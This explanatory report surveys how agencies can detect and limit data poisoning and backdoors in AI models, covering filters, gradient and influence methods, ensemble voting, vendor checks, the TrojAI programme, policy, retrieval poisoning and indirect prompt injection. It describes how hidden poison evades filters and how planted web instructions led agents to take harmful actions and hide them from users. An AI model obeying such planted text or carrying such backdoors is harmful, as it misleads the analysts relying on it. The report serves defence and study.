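None of the security measures described so far would stop the picture of a missile launcher captioned "crane lorry", so agencies also have to examine what their data contains. NSA and its partners recommend screening before every training or fine-tuning run, but they call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say prescribing exact methods is impractical. Each common method checks for a particular sign of poisoning, and an attacker who knows the sign can often avoid it.

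### Duplicates, metadata and reference data

Software finds exact copies by comparing cryptographic hashes. To find near-copies, it can break documents into short runs of words and count the runs that two documents share. Removing copies works against a propaganda network that publishes one article on hundreds of sites, but not against an attacker who varies each item. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, for example, had little in common except the trigger.

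Metadata checks look for missing or contradictory details, such as a satellite picture dated before the satellite reached orbit. They catch mistakes and careless forgeries, but an attacker who writes the metadata can make it consistent. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, AI research systems noticed a problem with a planted dataset in only about 7 percent of the runs in which they retrieved it. A reviewer may even see evidence of quality that isn't there, as when one system falsely stated that the dataset's creators had registered their study in advance. Prompts that asked for more critical work made the attack less successful but didn't reliably raise the detection rate.

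Cross-checking compares a record with data the agency already trusts. For example, software could compare a ship's reported track with radar images of the same waters. This comes closer than the other checks to testing whether a record is true, but it needs good reference data, which won't exist for a new missile launcher. The reference data can also be wrong. Before the Minab strike, software that checked labels against MIDB would have flagged a picture correctly labelled "school" as an error.

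### Statistical outliers and influence

Outlier detection relies on poisoned records differing statistically from clean ones. Software turns each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records lie close together, and flags any that lie far from the rest or form a small cluster of their own. It can also flag genuine records that are rare, and it may miss poison that resembles ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text outlier detectors and a language-model reviewer on poison written as normal, relevant questions and answers, and most of the configurations detected none of it.

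Some newer methods examine how a record would change the model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculated the gradient of each record and measured whether it was concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. A poisoned record's gradient tends to be more spread out because the record has to preserve the model's normal behaviour and also teach it to respond to the trigger.

GradSentry caught every poisoned record in four question-answering datasets, but its false alarm rate varied widely. When a tenth of the records were poisoned, the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged less than 0.1 percent of clean records in two datasets and 8 to 10 percent in the hardest one. On that dataset, an earlier clustering method had no false alarms but missed about 11 percent of the poisoned records.

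All the attacks in this test taught the model to send users to a malicious link. Such a link is a strange answer to a factual question, so GradSentry might do worse against a plausible false label. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record with a 7-billion-parameter model, so screening 10 million records would take two to six days.

Influence tracing works backwards from a bad answer to the training records that caused it. A common version compares the gradient of the bad answer with the gradient of each record. If the two gradients point the same way, training on that record made the bad answer more likely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several versions on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Methods that used only gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned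 examples with nearly 100 percent precision.

Tracing a bad answer back to the training data requires a trained model that someone has already seen fail. An agency could train a small trial model for this purpose, but it would have no bad answer to trace unless someone happened to use the trigger.

### Language-model reviewers and poison that looks normal

A language model can review far more text than analysts can, and it can judge meaning as well as word patterns. Its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a model missed almost 86 percent of one kind of poisoned text when told to give its verdict immediately, but only 3.75 percent when told to reason step by step first. The text under review may also contain hidden instructions telling the model to approve it.

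In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) compared how filters handle crude and well-hidden poison in training data. To make the hidden kind, they told a model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They deleted any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for that target, or in which a language model detected admiration. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as one that converted a temperature to Fahrenheit. Yet other models fine-tuned on them began to name the target as their favourite.

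| Filter | Crude backdoor caught | Clean records flagged in that test | Hidden poison caught | Records flagged in a separate clean dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100 percent | 0 percent | 4.1 to 5.1 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Language-model reviewer | 100 percent | 6 percent | 0.1 to 1.2 percent | 7.8 percent |

The language-model reviewer flagged clean text more often than hidden poison, probably because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to delete the answers it could recognise. An attacker could do the same with any public model, so an agency has reason to keep its choice of reviewer secret. Even when the researchers explained the attack to the reviewer and named the target, it caught at most 5.8 percent of the poison.

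The attack still worked against all 11 defences, including four outlier detectors. Rewording every answer with another model usually weakened the effect but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 60 percent of its answers after the rewording, compared with 80 percent when the researchers only deleted a random tenth of the data.

The effect also passed between unrelated models, for instance from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Labelling data with a model from a different family may therefore offer less protection than the earlier experiments on hidden traits suggested. But in the main tests all the training examples came from the poisoned source, so the attack would suit a supplier who provides a whole fine-tuning set better than an outsider who can slip in a few records. Draganov and colleagues also didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

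### Finding 250 poisoned records among 10 million

Even an accurate filter can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose 250 records in a dataset of 10 million are poisoned, and a filter catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the clean records. It would catch about 238 poisoned records and miss about 12. It would also flag about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 420 flagged records would be poisoned.

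The same filter would look excellent in a laboratory test with 10 percent of the records poisoned, because about 91 percent of its flags would be correct. Zhao and colleagues used 10 percent poisoned data in their main tests. The lowest share they tried, 1 percent, is 400 times the share in this example.

Reading every record the filter flagged would take one analyst about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years, at two minutes per record. A review team has several faster options.

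**Deleting everything flagged** removes only 1 percent of the clean data and leaves 12 poisoned records, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the gibberish experiments. That is a good trade for ordinary web text, but the records deleted from intelligence imagery might include the only pictures of a new weapon. An attacker who expected the filter could also plant 5,000 records so that about 250 got through.

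A team that reads 1,000 randomly chosen flagged records, which takes about 33 hours, has a 91 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned record. If the readers recognise it, they can search the whole dataset for the same trigger, website or user account. That search may also find the 12 poisoned records the filter missed.

Running the flagged records through a second filter with the same error rates would reduce them to about 226 poisoned and 1,000 clean ones, which one person could read in about 41 hours. It would also double the number of missed poisoned records to about 24. These figures assume that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but two filters that both look for unusual wording would tend to flag the same clean records.

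**Counting flags by source** can reveal poisoning concentrated in one source. A clean source with 10,000 records would normally have about 100 flagged. If all 250 poisoned records came from one source of that size, it would have about 335 flagged, far too many to be chance. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the poisoned records across many sources, but that takes more work.

All of these options depend on the 95 percent detection rate. If the filter caught only 6 percent, as with the hidden poison, about 235 of the 250 records would remain after the team deleted every flagged record.

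### Letting many models vote

An agency can also limit the damage from poisoned data it fails to find. NSA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models, since the poisoned data may affect only some of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Their method divides the dataset into separate slices, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes from the models. A hash of each record's contents determines its slice, so adding one record can't move the others.

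Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. An added poisoned record enters one slice and can affect only the model trained on it. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After r poisoned records:

new lead ≥ (n₁ − n₂) − 2r

If the lead is 320 votes, 159 poisoned records can reduce it to 2 but can't change the answer. A 160th could produce a tie. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned record completely controls its model, so a cleverer attack can't do better.

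The calculation also works for models already trained on suspect data. If their top answer leads by 320 votes, removing any 159 records wouldn't change it, so the agency doesn't need to know which records are poisoned. Altering a record can affect two slices, because it counts as removing one record and adding another, so the same lead protects against only 79 altered records. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

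An answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes to be guaranteed against the 250 poisoned records in the earlier example. If a filter had already removed all but 12 of them, a lead of 25 would be enough, provided the filter judges each record separately. If it compares records with one another, one poisoned record could change which clean records it removes from many slices.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures, Levine and Feizi's 50 models voted correctly 70 percent of the time. For at least half of the test pictures, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct even if an attacker added or removed nine training records. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 45 percent. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, 1,200 models reached 96 percent accuracy with a median guarantee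 of 448 records.

An agency can do much better if it trusts its images and doubts only the labels, as it might when a contractor labels its own satellite images. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole collection, while each uses labels only from its own slice. With this method, 1,000 models reached 89 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the median guarantee covered 392 changed labels.

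Training the models takes fairly little computation because each record goes to only one of them. In the version without shared features, the published training times add up to about 75 minutes for 50 models and five hours for 1,000. Using the models takes more computation because every model has to process every new picture.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models. They fine-tuned 500 small models, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. The median guarantee held against 249 poisoned examples out of 50,000. Accuracy rose from 40 percent before fine-tuning to 67 percent, but the time per answer on one graphics processor rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the models in parallel would avoid most of that delay but require far more hardware.

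Guaranteeing a long answer is harder because each word depends on the ones before it. With 20 models, the best method guaranteed about the first eight tokens against one poisoned example, but only about one token against nine poisoned examples. Voting often works better in practice than it is guaranteed to. When Ghitu and Wicker altered 10 percent of the data, voting reduced one attack's success rate from 49 to 6 percent.

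Later work has strengthened the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models' internals to measure how many false labels they can withstand. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is already close to the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn efficiently from small datasets.

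The guarantee doesn't ensure that an answer is correct, because all the models can learn the same outdated label if it appears in every slice. The guarantee also covers only the data that the agency divides into slices. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all started from the same foundation model, so a backdoor in that model could influence every vote.

### Diluting poison with clean data

NSA and its partners also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are only a few. One method they suggest is augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing records.

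Diluting poisoned data with clean data works when an attack depends on the poison's share of the total, as attacks that degrade a model's general performance do. The hidden admiration in Draganov and colleagues' experiments also depended on share. Their attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Clean data also helps against a targeted error, such as the mislabelled bomber, but only if it covers the same subject.

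Souly and colleagues found that, for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. A few hundred may be enough, so meeting the guidance's condition that the poisoned examples be few does not rule out a backdoor.

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and its backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. An agency could therefore save its most carefully checked data for the end of training, although this may not remove every backdoor.

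Adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, researchers told one model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael, then trained a second model on those lists. The lists contained no German, and the second model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time. The clean lists probably had this effect because they paired the number task with other names, which allowed the model to link German to Michael's name instead of to the task.

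The same thing happened with pictures. Researchers added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the model misread 9.8 percent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 percent, while adding 9,000 clean pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2 percent. In the German experiment, the backdoor also disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

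These experiments used small models and specially constructed poison, so they don't show that dilution usually backfires. They are still a reason not to rely on augmentation, because it adds slightly altered copies of clean records, the kind of similar data that strengthened the backdoors. Augmenting the whole dataset would also copy the poisoned records, increasing their number without changing their share.

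The results also mean that an agency testing a supplier's data should train the trial model on the same mixture as the final one. A batch could seem harmless in a trial run on its own and still produce a backdoor once developers combine it with similar clean data.

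## Accepting a model trained by someone else

A company that sells a foundation model usually keeps the training data and delivers only the finished parameters, or access to a computer that runs them. The agency therefore cannot screen the data as it would a supplier's dataset, and has to judge the model from the company's statements, any files it delivers and the model's behaviour.

### Models in use in late 2026

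Most public information about these purchases comes from the Pentagon, which includes DIA, NGA, NRO and NSA, though it seldom says which agency uses each model. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 eight companies agreed to deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Staff use a portal called GenAI.mil for unclassified work. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

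Anthropic is missing from the list of eight, although its Claude models were the first foundation models on classified military networks. The company wanted contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In February the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September the company lost a legal challenge to the designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic's designation followed a dispute about how its models could be used, so it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with Claude's training data.

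Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven's users had also tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok. Six weeks later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. That article relies on press reports from March for the difficulty of removing Claude, so Michael's account is better evidence of how far the move had gone. Neither source includes measurements of how well the new models perform.

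Replacing Claude left other AI models in Maven. Claude mainly helped users work with the system's other parts, while separate models detected objects in imagery, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. An agency that buys one system may therefore have to accept several models, each with its own maker and training data.

### What to ask the vendor

NSA and its partners say in their joint AI data guidance that a foundation model's developer should give assurances about its data and sources. Ideally, the developer also describes its filtering methods and supplies evidence that they work, such as test results. A vendor could produce that evidence by planting 1,000 harmless fake records in its raw data and counting how many its filters remove. The agency would need to know what the fakes looked like, because filters that catch crudely poisoned records can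 miss well-disguised ones.

The guidance also recommends a formal certification that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. If an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents among a billion and nobody has noticed them, the vendor can sign truthfully and the model may still have a backdoor. A vendor that never searched its data can also sign truthfully, so the certification gives vendors little reason to look. The agency should therefore ask what the vendor searched for, how and when, and require notice if the vendor later finds a problem.

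The vendor should also list any model that the delivered model was built from and any model that wrote or labelled its training data, because hidden traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. If someone later finds a backdoor in one of these models, the agency can use the list to identify which of its own models may have inherited it.

### Checking and testing the delivered model

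Staff can check the delivered files against the vendor's hashes and signature, as they would with a dataset. They need to check the accompanying code as well as the parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can build a backdoor into the architecture itself, for instance through a malicious component in the calculation.

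When a model runs on the vendor's computers, the agency has no files to check, and the vendor can change the model overnight. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to prevent any company from materially modifying a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can also ask the model the same questions every day and check whether its answers change, although a narrow change to the model might not affect those answers.

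The next step is to test the model on agency data that the vendor has never seen. If the vendor had the test, it could train the model to pass, deliberately or by accident. The Cipher Brief's opinion article recommends cases from the actual mission, including poisoned documents and invented citations. The fewer reports in the test, the more likely it is to miss rare errors. A model that makes a serious error on 1 percent of reports would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none on a test of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

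Ordinary tests are much worse at detecting backdoors. If the trigger is a programme name that appears in one report in 100,000, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen reports has only a 3 percent chance of including it.

The agency should approve the model only for the uses it has tested. The approval can name the version, the task, the kind of data and the actions the model may take. Passing a test on summarising shipping reports doesn't qualify a model to nominate targets, and a new version needs a new test. Tight limits reduce the harm a backdoor can do, but they also make the tool less useful. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. On the government systems, the official couldn't build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox.

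### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether someone who has only a finished model can detect a backdoor in it. The programme's researchers call such backdoors Trojans.

Its testers, led by the standards institute NIST, built collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams wrote software that estimated how likely a model was to have a backdoor, and the testers ran that software on models the teams had never seen. The teams generally had example models from the same round, so they had some idea what kind of backdoor to expect but didn't know the specific trigger. The first rounds tested image classifiers, and later ones covered text, object detection, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models.

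Two methods emerged. **Weight analysis** looks for unusual statistical patterns in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. **Trigger inversion** searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

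The teams' scores measured how often a detector rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the April 2024 round on language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. When the testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, scores varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5.

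Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. The result is still worrying, because an unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker if the trigger appears often in the model's input.

A detector can get a perfect score just by ranking the models correctly, but an agency with one model to judge also needs a cut-off between suspicious and safe. A cut-off chosen for one group of models may not suit another. TrojAI's detectors easily became too specialised for the models they were trained on, and many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They also raised false alarms over clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

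Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee removing a backdoor completely, so an agency that finds one may do better to reject the model than to repair it. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, and the programme didn't cover AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

### Backdoor tests for language models

Later work has made progress on language models, including the difficult case where the tester doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a model generate text freely, because it may reproduce poisoned examples it memorised during training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks instead for unusual changes fine-tuning made to the parameters. *What the Model Cannot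 See* (2026) tests for backdoors that make a model ignore certain passages of text.

| Test | What the tester knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| Changes in parameters, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Not the trigger, but clean models were available for comparison | Found every backdoored model and, after a correction, wrongly flagged none of 6 clean ones |
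| Ranking possible triggers, in *What the Model Cannot See* | A list of 192 candidates that included the trigger | Ranked the real trigger first for every backdoored model |
| Searching for the trigger from scratch, in *What the Model Cannot See* | Not the trigger | Never found it |

The scanner's 88 percent detection rate applies to backdoors that produce a fixed output, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test included only 13 clean models, so the actual false alarm rate could still be about 20 percent. The scanner may also do badly when a trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor.

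The test on changed parameters initially flagged two of the six clean models, because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the measurements. A vendor's training settings may differ from the tester's in many other ways, so an agency would need comparison models made with similar settings. The test also measures what fine-tuning changed, so it is better suited to finding a backdoor added during fine-tuning than one already in the original model.

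Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a certain kind of backdoor. If the scanner detects 88 percent of these backdoors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. If the scanner can't detect that kind of backdoor, the chance stays at about 1 percent.

An agency can also accept some uncertainty about a model and block suspicious prompts while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for language models fine-tuned with small sets of added parameters. Across nearly 25,000 test prompts, it rejected 98.5 percent of those with a trigger and let through 96.6 percent of the clean ones. At that rate, an office that sent 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would have about 340 blocked.

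Most of these tests need access to the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse to give. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NSA has a central role in a new government programme for testing models, but that the programme is voluntary and the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

### NGA's accreditation of imagery models

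NGA has a more formal process for imagery models, which began with its 2024 accreditation pilot. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the aim was to set a government standard for these models' reliability. Accreditation covers a programme's development and test procedures, according to NGA (2024).

By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign". According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win contracts. The campaign appears to continue the pilot on a larger scale.

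Good procedures make honest mistakes less likely, but a careful developer can still buy poisoned images from someone else. NGA could add a backdoor test to the accreditation. TrojAI's methods are better suited to imagery models than to chatbots, because imagery models are usually smaller and NGA could train clean ones for comparison.

### The rules in December 2026

The main policy is NSPM-11, which President Trump signed in June 2026 to replace the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It requires agencies to test AI systems and to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system they depend on. A backdoor would let an adversary do this. A contract can bind the vendor but not the person who poisoned the vendor's data, so agencies also need technical checks.

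The memorandum doesn't require vendors to disclose their training data or certify that it is clean. It gave officials until early September to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and until early October to submit standard testing methods and a strategy for baseline security. Agencies may classify the testing methods, so outsiders may never learn how strict they are. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

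NSPM-11 also orders agencies to set up shared exchanges for data and models. These could save several agencies from testing the same model separately, but a missed backdoor would then reach all of them. Each agency should at least repeat the tests whose results depend on how it uses the model.

ODNI's Directive 505 calls for minimum standards for documenting training data, but for a commercial model an agency can document only what the vendor reveals. Congress has addressed other parts of the problem. The intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 wrote NSA's AI Security Center into law and directed it to develop guidance against attacks on AI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to exclude AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. Banning a supplier doesn't protect against poisoned web pages, which can affect American models as easily as Chinese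 ones.

Two proposals would go further if they took effect. The General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, has drafted an AI clause that mainly covers what vendors may do with the government's data, such as training on it, and would do less to establish what is in the vendor's own data. A Senate bill from October would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report who has access to their models and training, and any sabotage of their data, according to Vincent. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, though it would cover only what the vendor knew.

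### Buying a model or training one

An agency that distrusts a vendor's data can train its own model, but NSPM-11 favours commercial and open-source technology unless security or the mission rules it out. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, gave another reason to buy, saying innovation in computer vision was increasingly concentrated in private companies, according to ISS Tracker's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*.

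| Choice | Cost | Capability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a foundation model | The vendor spreads the cost of training over many customers | Highest for general language work | The vendor controls the training data and perhaps later changes |
| Buy one and fine-tune it | Adds the cost of preparing agency data | Often better at the agency's own tasks | The agency controls only the added data |
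| Train a specialised model | Labelling can be expensive, as with NGA's contract worth up to $708 million | Can be strong at one narrow task | The agency can control all the data and the finished files |
| Train a foundation model | Very high if it is to match the best commercial models | Probably far behind them | The agency chooses the data but can't read it all |

Computing power isn't always the main obstacle to training a model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, about the size of the largest in the 250-document experiments, would need about 2 × 10²² operations. A modern AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 14,000 hours, costing roughly $42,000 at $3 an hour. A classified computing centre would charge more, and the model would still be far weaker than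 the best commercial ones.

Checking the text would cost much more, because reading a collection of that size would take analysts thousands of working years. The agency would have to use automated filters, as a vendor does, and would probably have to train on much of the same public text. Training its own foundation model would let the agency keep the original data and investigate a suspected backdoor, but it wouldn't make the data clean.

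The case for an agency training its own model is stronger with imagery. The agency can take the pictures from its own satellites, control who labels them and keep a sealed test set, and the resulting model can be small enough for TrojAI's methods. For summarising and translation, buying a model is usually more realistic, provided the agency doesn't depend on a single vendor. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake. If an agency finds a backdoor in one model, it can switch to a second, but only if staff have already tested the second model for the same work.

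## Checking live inputs and recovering from bad data

A model with no backdoor can still give a wrong answer if it reads a false document. Suppose an analyst asks who now uses a harbour depot, and software retrieves five documents for the model. The model can draw only on those documents and what it learned in training, and developers usually want it to favour the documents because they are newer. Someone who gets a false document into those five may therefore change the answer without altering the model.

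### False documents in a retrieval system

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure this danger, in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 factual questions, picked a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 model, it gave the chosen wrong answer to between 91 and 99 percent of the questions, depending on the database. Before the attack, it had answered 70 to 83 percent correctly. The millions of other texts offered little protection because the false ones only had to outrank those on the same subject.

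The models in that experiment are now obsolete, and the set-up favoured the attacker because five false texts could fill all five retrieval places. The attack worked less often when the system retrieved more than five texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), it succeeds only when the false texts outnumber those with the correct answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and found them much weaker on expanded versions of the standard datasets, although more advanced retrieval systems remained susceptible. But *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites later attacks that need only one false document per question.

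Newer models can also give too much weight to a single source. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers put one plausible false article at the top of the search results for six leading models. The models did little extra searching, and their accuracy fell sharply even though they could freely open accurate articles. The danger is greater for research agents, which plan their own searches. *FORGE* (2026) describes how a false document found early can change what an agent looks for next, lead it to more false material and introduce false claims into the final report.

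An attacker may be able to reach deep-research agents without owning a website, by posting on sites where users write the content. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that such sites supplied 17 to 23 percent of the web addresses that three open research agents retrieved, and 12.1 percent of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research.

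Filters that inspect each document before the model reads it may perform worse in use than in published tests. Of 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report the filter's false alarm rate at its working setting. In at least eight, the false passages repeated the target question word for word, which made them easier to detect. When the researchers removed the repeated question, 93 percent of the passages still reached the filter stage, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19 to 76 percent.

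Some filters also reject a lot of good material. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter that looks for contradictions between documents rejected 42 percent of clean documents. Such a filter is especially risky for intelligence work, because the document that contradicts all the others may be the only accurate one.

### Instructions hidden in a source

Attackers can also put instructions for the model in a web page, a technique called **indirect prompt injection**. A language model receives its developer's rules, the analyst's question and the retrieved page as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to treat the three differently, but no firm barrier separates them, so it may follow a sentence in the page as if the analyst had written it.

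An analyst may never see an instruction planted in a web page that an AI reads. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. Four reached the model as ordinary text, including some that styling hid from people, because the software that extracts a page's words ignores that styling. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions, and both also answered a sixth that only software could read. These are small personal tests, but criminals have tried the same thing on live websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler found pages with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

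An open-source intelligence tool reads large numbers of pages that a hostile state could have written. In *When the Source Attacks Back*, the investigator Dekens (2026) warns that an instruction hidden in a page could make the tool skip the one post that contradicts a narrative, or play down a discrepancy. The analyst would receive a tidy summary and might spend days on the wrong person or place. This failure is plausible, but Dekens does not document a case of it.

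The largest public test was a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt generally succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A similar attack could hide a report that an analyst needs.

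Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark of strong attacks from such competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2 percent against the most resistant model from another company and 24 to 53 percent against most of the rest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks through chat but 3.77 percent of those hidden in outside content.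 OpenAI says its later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust.

Even a low rate of successful attacks can matter when a tool reads a lot of material. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 benchmark runs, or 0.07 percent. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who planted instructions in 1,000 pages that the tool read would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50).

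Fixed benchmarks can also make a model look safer than it is, because attackers learn. Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts in July, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate was 4.8 percent by September, after the testers added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt to the test.

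| What Fable 5.1 was doing | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, against the stronger of two trained attackers | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.9 percent | 12.8 percent |
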